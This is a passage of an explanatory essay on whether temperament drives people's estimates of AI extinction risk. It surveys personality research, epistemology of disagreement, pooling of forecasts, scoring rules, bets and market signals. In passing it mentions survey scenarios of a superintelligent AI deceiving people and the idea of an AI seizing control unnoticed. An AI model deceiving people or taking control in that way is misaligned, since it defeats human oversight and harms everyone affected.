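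*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) also links attitudes to AI with politics. It reports five survey experiments in which American conservatives trusted AI less because they saw it as riskier. The experiments predate ChatGPT and were done before the "tech right" took up faster AI development as a cause. If the pattern has changed since then, distrust of AI is not a fixed consequence of a conservative temperament.

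### Beliefs about the end of the world

Critics sometimes describe fear of AI as a modern version of an old religious fear of the apocalypse. Matthew Billet and three other psychologists studied such fears in *End of world beliefs are common*, published in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 American adults who belonged to one of several religious groups or to none. Nearly a third believed the world would end within their lifetime.

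The researchers asked people how soon they thought the end would come, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much personal control they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. They then randomly assigned each person to consider one of five kinds of global risk. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, says the technological kind included unregulated AI. Only about a fifth of participants, or roughly 280 people, would have considered that kind, and AI was only part of it.

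People who thought the end of the world was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget. Those who expected humans to cause the end also saw more risk, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures to prevent a disaster. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also supported extreme measures, and the researchers could not explain why.

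These patterns remained after Billet and his colleagues controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, so beliefs about how history will end seem to matter in addition to anxiety. The results don't fit the religious comparison well either. Nonreligious participants thought the end was further off than religious ones did, and they didn't welcome it. People who are alarmed about AI expect a terrible end that humans would cause and can still prevent. Someone who expects a divinely ordained end may share their sense of urgency but has much less reason to want a treaty.

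Billet doesn't take his results as a reason to dismiss warnings. In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, he says that apocalyptic beliefs have consequences whether or not they are accurate, and that the world faces real catastrophic risks.

Faith in science has a comparable influence on optimists. *Conditional Values* (2026) compared many possible predictors of people's views of AI across countries, and the strongest was a general belief that science and technology do good. But this belief added only a little to what the other questions had already captured. When the researchers removed it from their statistical model and compared one person who favours AI with one who doesn't, the model identified the right one about two percentage points less often. The belief was also a much weaker predictor in some countries than in others.

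Belief in science need not come from temperament. Someone whose child survived because of a vaccine has evidence for that belief, though the evidence is about past technologies and may not apply to AI.

### What nobody has measured

In one survey, 325 participants took tests of the Dark Triad and the Big Five and rated risks from existing kinds of AI. They also read scenarios, based on Bostrom's 2014 book, in which a sufficiently intelligent AI deceives people, and judged how plausible and how probable these were. Machiavellianism and psychopathy helped to predict how people saw the risks from existing AI. The Dark Triad was linked to judgements about the deceptive AI only among people who said they knew something about machine learning. Because this last result comes from a subgroup, it needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

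Stein and colleagues had found that the same three traits made almost no difference to whether people liked AI. The two results are compatible, because liking AI is different from judging its risks. In another of their samples, scores on the questionnaire correlated at 0.60 with liking voice assistants such as Alexa and at 0.68 with liking robots. Even Hubinger, who fears extinction, might well score high on it, since he chooses to work at Anthropic.

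| Study | People | Personality or outlook | What they answered about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | 298 US adults | Big Five, Dark Triad, conspiracy mentality | General attitude |
| *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* | 543 people, international | Locus of control, risk aversion | General attitude, neglect of dangers |
| *P(doom) versus AI optimism* | 402 US adults | Big Five, loneliness, self-esteem | Agreement with hopes and worries |
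| *End of world beliefs are common* | 1,409 US adults | Apocalyptic beliefs, neuroticism | Severity of technological risks, for about a fifth of them |
| Dark Triad survey | 325 people | Dark Triad, Big Five | Everyday risks, probability of AI deception |
| *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* | 664 engineering students | None | p(doom) as a percentage |

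Only the last row contains estimates of p(doom), and it includes no measure of personality. No published study appears to have compared AI researchers' or forecasters' personality test results with their estimates of the probability of extinction. Findings about the public may not apply to them, because someone who has never thought about AI takeover has little except a feeling to answer with, whereas a researcher also has arguments and experience. But where the arguments don't settle the question, a researcher's temperament might still determine whether she writes 2% or 20%.

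Such a study would need about 260 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the Japanese one for neuroticism. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 and the adversarial collaboration had 22, so even if the organisers had handed out personality tests, they would probably have missed an effect of that size.

The only direct evidence is anecdotal. Someone on an online forum who suspected that temperament drives the disagreement asked people working in AI how concerned they were about AI and how willing they were to take risks. The asker was very concerned about AI and prone to anxiety. But a former professional poker player, who described himself as very calm in emergencies, was also far more worried than the general public. A few volunteers can't show how common either type is, but his case shows that a calm, risk-tolerant person can be alarmed about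 AI.

### Do hopeful or gloomy people judge better?

Even if temperament shapes people's estimates of the risk, it might make those estimates more accurate. Optimists and pessimists can each cite well-known psychology that appears to show the other side is biased.

People alarmed about AI can cite optimism bias, the tendency to expect a better future than the evidence justifies. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their chances of 42 events, such as owning a home or getting divorced, with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than others to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. In 2011 Tali Sharot and her colleagues asked people to estimate their chances of misfortunes such as robbery, then told them how often these happen. People revised their estimates more when the news was better than expected than when it was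 worse.

Critics think the methods exaggerate the bias. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn pointed out in 2011 that accurate people can look optimistic in Weinstein's test. Suppose 10 people in 100 will get a disease, and everyone knows whether they are one of them. Ninety people correctly put their risk 10 percentage points below average and ten correctly put it 90 points above, so the average difference is zero. But on a scale from –3 to +3, the ninety might answer –1 and the ten can answer no more than +3. The average is then –0.6, which looks like optimism even though nobody is mistaken. Harris, Hahn and others later argued that Sharot's result could arise among rational people, because good and bad news that look equally large can justify changing an estimate by different amounts. Sharot and a colleague replied that the bias remains when researchers correct for this.

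The disputed experiments on optimism bias concern people's expectations for their own lives. Weinstein's students thought they would do better than their classmates, but that comparison doesn't apply to human extinction, which would kill everyone. People can also be too hopeful about their own marriages while being too gloomy about the world. Optimism bias is therefore a reason for an AI executive to distrust his confidence in his own company, but weak evidence that people in general underestimate p(doom).

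Pessimists can also cite "depressive realism", the idea that mildly depressed people see the world more accurately. It comes from experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button and then judged how much control they had over a green light. When the light came on often regardless of what they did, students who weren't depressed tended to think they were controlling it, while depressed students were more accurate.

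The idea became famous, but later studies gave it little support. Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies in 2012 and found that depressed people were only very slightly more accurate, and on average were still too positive. In 2022 Amelia Dev and her colleagues repeated the original type of experiment with an online sample and a group of students, and did not find the effect in either. Since depressed people don't seem to be better at judging their control over a green light, there is little reason to think that gloomy people see AI more accurately.

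EBSCO's *Pessimism (psychology)* describes the researcher Hecht's view that people move between optimism and pessimism as their circumstances change. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% after a bad month might reasonably reconsider that estimate after a good one.

Being hopeful or gloomy may matter less to accuracy than how a person handles evidence. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues found that the more accurate forecasters tended to do better on reasoning tests and to be more willing to look for evidence against their own views. But they were forecasting political events that were usually less than a year away, so they soon learned whether they had been right.

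## Whether a judgement shaped by temperament can still be reasonable

People who forecast human extinction don't get that kind of feedback, so they need another way to decide whether to trust a judgement that their temperament may have shaped. In *Pragmatism*, a series of lectures from 1906 and 1907, James described the history of philosophy as largely a "clash of human temperaments". He thought a philosopher's temperament biases him more strongly than any of his stated premises. But nobody accepts temperament as a reason, so the philosopher offers only impersonal reasons and never mentions his most powerful premise.

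James contrasted "tender-minded" thinkers, who go by principles and tend to be optimistic, with "tough-minded" ones, who go by facts and tend to be pessimistic. He admitted that the grouping was partly arbitrary and that most people are a mixture. His grouping fits the dispute over AI badly, because in the adversarial collaboration the worried participants trusted theory more and the sceptics trusted history more.

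James's essay "The Will to Believe" is more useful here. The mathematician W. K. Clifford had argued that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. James replied that knowing the truth and avoiding error are "two separable laws" (text reproduced by the University of Notre Dame). Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but also misses every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to avoid battle forever rather than risk a wound. He added that a person who waits for sufficient evidence is also moved by passion, because she has let her fear of error overrule her hope of finding the truth (quoted in *The True and the Useful*, Broadview Press, 2011).

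James was defending religious faith, and he allowed people to believe without enough evidence only when the evidence could not settle the question and they could not avoid choosing. He also treated belief as a matter of yes or no. Someone who can put the risk at 5% has less need to commit to yes or no, but she still has to decide how far to go beyond what the evidence establishes.

### If you had been someone else

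The philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist family in Montreal and remained a committed egalitarian. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he asked whether he was entitled to views he held because of his upbringing. He imagined identical twin sisters separated at birth, one raised as a Presbyterian and the other as a Catholic. When they meet twenty years later, each already knows the other's arguments and how to answer them. Then each realises that she would almost certainly hold her sister's faith if she had been raised in her sister's home.

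Cohen found the same problem in technical philosophy. In 1961 he chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements, while Harvard philosophers tended to reject it (Vavova 2016, *Irrelevant Influences*). An analytic statement, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean, whereas the truth of a synthetic one also depends on the world. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he probably accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

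Cohen's argument has three premises. It is irrational to believe something rather than a rival claim without a good reason for preferring it. A person has no such reason if she can't justifiably think her grounds are better than her opponent's. Many people can see that their upbringing, rather than better grounds, explains why they disagree with others. Together they imply that many ordinary convictions are irrational. Cohen was not sure the argument was sound, because hardly anyone thinks such convictions are irrational.

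Cohen's argument about upbringing applies equally well to temperament. An anxious researcher who puts the risk from AI at 20% may suspect that a calmer version of herself would have read the same papers and said 2%. If neither temperament provides better grounds, the argument counts against both figures.

Cohen made an exception for people who can point to better evidence. Someone raised to believe that the Earth is round would have believed it flat if he had grown up among flat-earthers, but he can show that he is right. Nobody in the dispute over extinction can do this. The political theorist Brian Barry offered a harder case, in which two people disagree about how good a play is because different features impress them, and neither seems irrational. Cohen answered that each can comfortably keep his opinion if he thinks he is the better judge of plays, but that keeping it is peculiar once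 he admits that they disagree only because of their backgrounds.

### When the cause of a belief counts against it

Every belief has causes, and many causes are also good reasons. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and justifies it. According to Vavova, White thinks that irrelevant causes such as upbringing are worrying only because they draw attention to disagreement. On this account, Cohen should be troubled that able philosophers at Harvard reject his view, but the story of how he came to hold it gives him no further reason for doubt. White also distrusts the demand that people prove their own reliability by independent means, because nobody can check all of their reasoning without using some of it.

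Vavova thinks the cause of a belief can matter even when nobody disagrees with it. She imagines an experiment in which a woman watches a short video, reads data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients, and becomes convinced that it does. The experimenters then tell her that half of the participants saw a video with hidden cues that made them find the data compelling whatever its merits. They won't tell her which video she saw. It would be absurd for her to reason that, since pet therapy works and she believes it does, she must have seen the normal video.

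The woman has learned that there is a 50% chance she watched such a video, whereas the experimenter might have watched one only in the sense that anybody might. On Vavova's principle, people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. They don't have to prove that they are reliable, so the principle avoids the general scepticism that worries White.

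On this principle, whether Cohen could reasonably keep his belief depends on what he knew about the two universities. He considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, and one group must be wrong about the distinction, so he had good reason to think the error might be his. If he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was extremely charismatic and Oxford's was a bore, he could have suspected Harvard students of following their teacher for bad reasons and kept his belief.

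A passing mood, like the hidden cues, can change a judgement without being evidence for it. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to read a newspaper-style account of a death and then estimate how often various other causes kill people. Readers of the sad stories gave higher estimates even for causes unrelated to the story. If a researcher raises her estimate of AI risk after a bereavement, she has independent reason to distrust the increase.

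A lifelong temperament is more like Cohen's choice of university. Neither gloomy nor hopeful people have proved to be better judges, so when an anxious person and a calm person disagree, neither has independent grounds for preferring their own estimate. If they disagree because of temperament, both should move their estimates closer together. The correction may be small, since personality only weakly predicts attitudes to AI, but neither person can calculate it without a measurement of how much personality affects estimates of extinction risk.

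Yarandi (2023) suggests that when learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up, the worry is a reason to investigate further. An anxious researcher needn't abandon her 20% estimate, but she should go back over the steps that led to it.

### More than one reasonable answer

Some philosophers hold that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable opinion, a view called permissivism. On this view, a judgement shaped by temperament may still be reasonable. Its defenders point to juries that divide over a difficult case and scientists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, since it seems harsh to call one side irrational. One scientist may care most about how much a theory explains and another about how simple it is, and both priorities seem reasonable.

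Even if permissivism is right and several opinions about AI are reasonable, someone can still reach one of them unreasonably. Vavova points out that bias can make people violate their own standards of reasoning. For example, a sceptic might demand experimental proof from people who fear AI but accept a loose analogy with electricity from people who don't.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, gives permissivism a mathematical basis. Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, traces to James the central idea that what people should believe depends partly on their attitude to epistemic risk, the risk of being wrong. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, the theory scores probabilities for accuracy and uses a rule to choose among them. Pettigrew builds the attitude to risk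 into that rule.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a probability *q*. Her penalty for inaccuracy is (1 − *q*)² if the catastrophe happens and *q*² if it doesn't. Before she has any evidence, she can't weight these penalties by how likely they are, so she needs another way to balance the best case against the worst. If she is extremely averse to error, she considers only the worst case and chooses 50%, because any other figure could earn a larger penalty. If she is bolder, she might give 80% of the weight to the best case. For *q* below 50%, the best case is that no catastrophe happens, so her weighted penalty is

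0.8 × *q*² + 0.2 × (1 − *q*)²,

which is smallest when *q* is 20%. By symmetry, 80% does just as well. She then updates her starting probability on the evidence. The table shows the results when the evidence is 10 times, and then 10,000 times, as probable if no catastrophe is coming as if one is.

| Starting probability | After evidence of 10 to 1 | After evidence of 10,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% | 0.0025% |
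| 50% | 9.1% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 28.6% | 0.04% |

Strong evidence makes all three estimates tiny, but weak evidence leaves them far apart. The evidence about AI is probably closer to the weak case, so people who start with different estimates can still disagree after reading much of the same material. The starting estimates also depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Someone extremely averse to error who distinguished a hundred possible futures, only one of them catastrophic, would start at 1% instead of 50%.

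Epistemic risk is the risk of being wrong, which is different from the risk of being harmed. In the example, fear of error moves a person's estimate towards 50%, well below the most alarming estimate. Fear of dying in a catastrophe is not a reason to think a catastrophe likely. It should instead affect the decision about what to do, because it raises the loss from a catastrophe and so lowers the probability at which precautions are worth taking. Suppose a woman would estimate the risk at 4% when calm, but says 8% because the outcome would be so terrible. If she then compares 8% with a threshold of 5% that already allows for how terrible the outcome would be, she has counted the same fear twice.

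Critics say that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. White argued in 2005 that if the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, a person might as well take a pill that gives her one of them at random. A permissivist can reply that the evidence supports one answer better by the person's own standards, so half the time the pill would give her an opinion she should reject.

This reply works for two people with different standards, but not for the bold person in the example. Her rule permits both 20% and 80%, so she could switch from one to the other without learning anything. Pettigrew accepts that a single person may have a range of rational options, though a narrower range than people in general have. Schwarz prefers a model in which a person's aversion to error ideally leaves her with one starting point, so that a change in her attitude to risk can't produce "dramatic and incomprehensible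 changes in belief". Schwarz's version seems better for disputes like this one, because people can respect a forecaster who has always been bolder than they are, but would rightly ignore one who moved from 20% to 80% overnight without citing new evidence.

### Disagreement between equals

Even if two people's estimates are both reasonable, each still has to decide how to respond to the other's. In 2007 David Christensen imagined two friends who often work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, equally well. One evening one gets $43 and the other $45. Before they began, each would have said that if they disagreed, either was equally likely to be wrong. Christensen concludes that both should become much less confident in their answers. Adam Elga defended a similar position that year, often called the equal weight view, which gives the opinion of an equally reliable person as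 much weight as one's own.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view can make the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 1%. One person reads it correctly and says 1%, while her equally able colleague misreads it and says 30%. If both move to the midpoint, they end up at about 15%, and she gains nothing from having reasoned well. In 2005 Kelly thought she could largely ignore the disagreement. By 2010 he accepted that her colleague's opinion is evidence, but held that she should weigh it together with everything else she knows.

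Kelly is right about which estimate the evidence supports, but the two colleagues can't use his answer to find out which of them misread it, because both think they read it correctly. When the evidence is as hard to interpret as it is for AI, this seems a strong reason for each to move at least part of the way toward the other's estimate.

Elga himself doubted that people in large political and moral disputes are equals in the relevant sense. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so each can set abortion aside and still find reasons to think the other a poor judge. The same could happen with AI, since the camps also disagree about how fast societies change and how much to trust theory. But if everyone reasoned this way, two groups with opposed but equally elaborate worldviews could keep dismissing each other's judgement indefinitely.

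Past forecasts are a more neutral way to compare the two camps. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, neither the worried nor the unworried forecasters scored better on near-term questions. Those scores are weak evidence of anyone's skill at forecasting extinction, but they give neither camp a reason to ignore the other. Given that, the participants in the adversarial collaboration moved remarkably little towards each other's views.

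People can also avoid compromising by deciding that their opponents are biased, a move Ballantyne examines in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015). As his title suggests, the people who make this charge may be biased too. In studies published in 2002, Emily Pronin and her colleagues found that people generally think they are less prone to bias than others. An optimist who attributes his opponent's fears to anxiety therefore needs some reason, apart from her conclusion, to think that anxiety has affected her judgement more than hope has affected his.

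### How to split the difference

Two people can agree to give each other's estimates equal weight and still disagree about what to do, because there is more than one way to average them. In that collaboration, the median estimates were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned participants. The simple average is about 10%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are about 0.0012 for the sceptics and 0.25 for the concerned group. This gives odds of 0.0173, or a probability of about 1.7%. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 5%, it would be justified using the simple average but not the geometric mean.

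The simple average makes sense if one of the two groups has the right picture of the world and nobody knows which. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.12% or 20%, the overall risk is about 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are interpreting the same evidence and their errors multiply or divide the odds by some factor.

The two methods also differ in whether it matters if the groups pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both groups see evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. With the geometric mean, the pooled estimate is about 15% in either order. With the simple average, it is 53% if they pool first and 36% if they update first. The average gives the same result in either order only if the evidence also increases the weight on the concerned group, because the evidence was more likely on that group's view of the world.

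Very low estimates also pull the geometric mean down much further than the average. If the sceptics had said 0.0001%, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. The geometric mean is therefore risky when some people write a tiny number just to mean "hardly any chance". Ville Satopää and his colleagues found in 2014 that methods based on the odds worked well for the political questions in the Good Judgment Project, but many of those questions were about events that were neither extremely rare nor unprecedented.

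For this dispute, the average is better justified, because the groups differ in their whole pictures of how the world works. But the weights need not be equal. Someone who thinks the concerned group has a 25% chance of being right gets a weighted average of 5.1%, and someone who gives it a 10% chance gets 2.1%. Each would have to defend that weight with evidence both camps could accept, and very little exists.

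### Checks on one's own judgement

In 2006 Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a reversal test to check whether people prefer something only because it is the status quo. If someone thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction, we ask whether it would be good to change it in the other. If she objects to both, she should explain why the present level happens to be about right.

The pace of AI development is such a quantity. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, 29% were most optimistic about the current pace, so under the test they would have to explain why progress at half or twice the speed would be worse. They may have a good reason, such as the disruption that any change would cause. Similarly, if someone opposes a deliberate slowdown but would not regret an equal one caused by a shortage of chips, she probably objects to government interference, or to change as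 such, rather than to slower progress.

Little experimental evidence shows that the test improves judgement. The test also can't detect anxiety or hopefulness, since an anxious person who wants slower progress and a hopeful one who wants faster progress both pass.

Considering the opposite is a better check on bias than trying to be fair. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Students tended to find the study they agreed with more convincing and to become more extreme in their views. Telling them to be fair and unbiased didn't help. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers told them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

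People who cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence of danger need to say what would have reassured them, and people who blame it on a badly secured test should ask whether they would also have dismissed good behaviour in that test as uninformative.

A person can also average her own estimates. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people in 2009 to guess the dates of historical events, then to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first alone, though averaging the first guess with another person's helped more. A second guess from the same person probably shares many of the first one's errors, including any due to temperament.

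Training also helped in the Good Judgment Project, where less than an hour of instruction improved forecasters' accuracy by roughly 6–11% compared with those who had none. The course combined several techniques, including looking up how often similar events had happened and averaging different estimates, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Of these techniques, looking up similar events helps least with AI, because people disagree about which past events are similar.

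## What forecasters and experts stand to gain or lose

The Good Judgment Project also gave its forecasters a reason to be honest. It graded them with a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best average score when they report the probabilities they actually believe.

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a woman believes that an event has a 20% chance of happening.

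| What she reports | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% does best by reporting 20%, because the penalty is the square of the gap between her forecast and the outcome. If the penalty were the gap itself, she would expect to lose 0.32 by reporting 20% and only 0.2 by reporting 0%, so she would do better to hide her doubts.

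No scoring rule can reward forecasters for reporting their true probability of extinction. Most of today's forecasters will be dead by 2100, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to pay them. A forecaster who cares only about the scores she will live to see can ignore the score she would get if extinction happened. Under a quadratic scoring rule, her penalty is then the square of the probability she reports, so she minimises it by reporting 0%, however likely she thinks extinction is.

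The Brier score also does little to discourage careless forecasts of rare events, even when the question will be resolved on time. A sceptic who thinks the probability is 0.1% but writes 1% adds only 0.000081 to his expected penalty. If the organisers deducted $1,000 per point of penalty, he would lose about eight cents on average.

### Scoring without an answer

In 2021 Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring as a substitute. The organisers split skilled forecasters into two groups and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to be looking for the truth should predict a median close to her own best guess at the truth. When Karger and his colleagues tried this on questions whose answers could be checked, it produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did.

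Reciprocal scoring works less well when people know that they disagree. A forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 20%, but knows that the other group will say 1%, scores best by writing 1%. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament therefore gave their own beliefs and, separately, predicted what others would say. Those predictions can show whether someone understands the other group. But two groups with the same blind spot could predict each other perfectly and both be wrong about AI.

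Organisers can also score people on nearer events that bear on the risk. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger describes one such question from the adversarial collaboration, about whether two major powers would declare war and fight for at least a year by 2030. The concerned participants said a war would change their estimates a lot, perhaps because it would set off a rush to build military AI. Organisers can use a Brier score to reward honest forecasts of the war, but not honest statements of what it would imply about extinction.

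### Paying the pessimist first

In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a bet that pays the pessimist in advance, so that he can enjoy the money before the world ends. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date. Yudkowsky, impressed by Caplan's perfect record in public bets, asked him to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit that record to save the world.

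The bet is in effect a loan from Caplan to Yudkowsky. Doubling money in 13 years takes a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of 5.5%, and Caplan says he was mainly betting that real rates would stay below that. A bank can't collect its debts after the end of the world either, so if a bank would lend to Yudkowsky at 4%, he should borrow there instead, whatever he thinks of AI. We can infer rather little about his estimate of the risk from the terms of the bet.

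A newer bet is harder to explain as a cheap loan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Greg Colburn $250, for which Colburn will owe him $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. That is a real interest rate of more than 18% a year. If Colburn values money equally now and in 2030, he can expect to gain only if he puts the risk above 50%. But the sum is small, and a person might give up $250 just to show publicly that he is serious. Larger bets need a good deal of trust, because the optimist has to believe that the pessimist will be able to repay him. A pessimist who sets the money aside to reassure him doesn't get to enjoy it early.

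Caplan adds that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years. Not borrowing is inconsistent only if the person's estimate of the risk is high. Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, which lowers the effective interest rate on a loan by about one percentage point, too little to make anyone remortgage a house. Someone who is 95% sure that everyone will be dead within ten years puts the risk at about 26% a year and should be glad to borrow at most ordinary interest rates, unless he cares about something other than his own spending.

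Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that he used to think people who bet were fools and now thinks people who don't bet are "knaves". A reader objected that someone can be confident and still hate to lose. The reader is right, and someone who refuses a $100 bet might just not want to bother. Refusing good odds is stronger evidence of doubt when the person makes the claim constantly and in public.

In some bets about AI, either side could win and collect while everyone is still alive. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, stands to win $5,000 if AI changes the world economy dramatically by the end of 2044. He suspects it will but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. The result should show which of them better understood the speed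 of change, but not necessarily whether AI is dangerous, because Karnofsky could win even if AI brings prosperity.

### Should people who expect doom bet against the market?

Tyler Cowen thinks the stock market offers a better test. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), he tells people who fear AI to buy "seriously out of the money puts". A put option is the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays only if the market crashes. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these options as an insurance premium and keeping the rest of one's savings in ordinary investments. He suspects few worriers do this because, deep down, they don't expect things to be so bad.

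The journalist Tom Chivers had said that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with some chance that it kills everyone. Betting against the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen replied that many of the bad scenarios include a period of visible crisis, when the options would pay out well before anyone died.

Others objected that an AI could take control of everything before anyone noticed. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen points out that the people who say this have already noticed the danger. He asks why nobody else would see it as the evidence accumulates and, if the evidence won't persuade anyone else, why these people are so sure.

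Cowen's reply is strong against anyone who expects a series of worsening incidents. Investors do react to frightening ideas about AI. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a fictional account of 2028 in which AI agents had replaced much of the white-collar workforce and consumer spending had collapsed. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market's fall that week might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

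But whether the options are worth buying depends on when the buyer expects a catastrophe, as well as how likely he thinks it is. An option that costs $1,000 and pays $30,000 if shares fall by half within a year is profitable on average if the chance of such a crash is above 3.3%. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, spread evenly over the rest of the century, adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to the chance of a crash that other investors already expect. That gives him little reason to buy, especially as sellers usually charge more for this protection than it pays out on average. Someone who puts the risk at 50% by 2030, and expects markets to panic beforehand, has an excellent reason to buy, and ought to explain why if he hasn't done so.

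The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that people worried about AI have mostly advised him to bet on it. They told him to buy shares in Nvidia, which paid off well, and some recommend options that pay if the whole market soars. They think AI will become extremely powerful and that this might kill everyone, but the first belief matters more to an investor. In financial terms, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that the worriers' position is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

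Shapira answered Cowen with a "doomer DCF". A DCF, or discounted cash flow, is a calculation of what a share is worth from the profits it will bring. He concludes that a person who expects doom can still justify the market's price of about 20 times expected earnings. In the simplest version of the method, the multiple is 1 divided by the difference between the return investors want and the growth rate of profits. If they want 8% and expect growth of 3%, the multiple is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. Adding a 5% yearly risk of extinction and 5 points of extra growth from AI leaves it at 20, because the two cancel out. So it's impossible to tell from share prices whether investors expect both or neither.

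What people bet against often doesn't show what they truly believe, contrary to Cowen's wider claim. Most homeowners in California have no earthquake insurance, though hardly any of them doubt that earthquakes happen. Failing to buy options is some evidence that a person's fear is weaker than he says, but laziness and ignorance of finance explain it about as well.

### Interest rates

Interest rates don't have the same ambiguity, according to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. If people expect to be much richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save now. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason to save at all. Either way fewer people lend, and borrowers must pay more. In the standard model,

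real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *γ* × growth in consumption,

where *γ* is the risk aversion from Jones's model. If impatience is 1% and *γ* is 1, ordinary growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%. Chow and his co-authors define successful transformative AI as growth of more than 30% a year, which would give a rate above 31%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the theory with data on inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. In the essay where they first made the argument, they concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the markets are badly wrong.

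In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says the 30-year real rate in the United States was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years but well within the historical range. He takes this as a sign that investors don't expect anything like 30% growth soon. He also says a smaller boom, with 5% growth, would be hard to detect.

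A moderate fear of extinction would be harder still to detect. A 10% chance of extinction over the next 30 years is a yearly risk of about 0.35%, so on this model it should raise the 30-year rate by about a third of a percentage point. Rates have risen by three points or more since the pandemic, which Halperin attributes mostly to central banks fighting inflation, and that rise could easily include a third of a point from fear of extinction. The interest-rate test is therefore evidence against the claim that markets expect explosive growth or near-certain doom within a few years, but it can't show whether investors put the risk at 10%.

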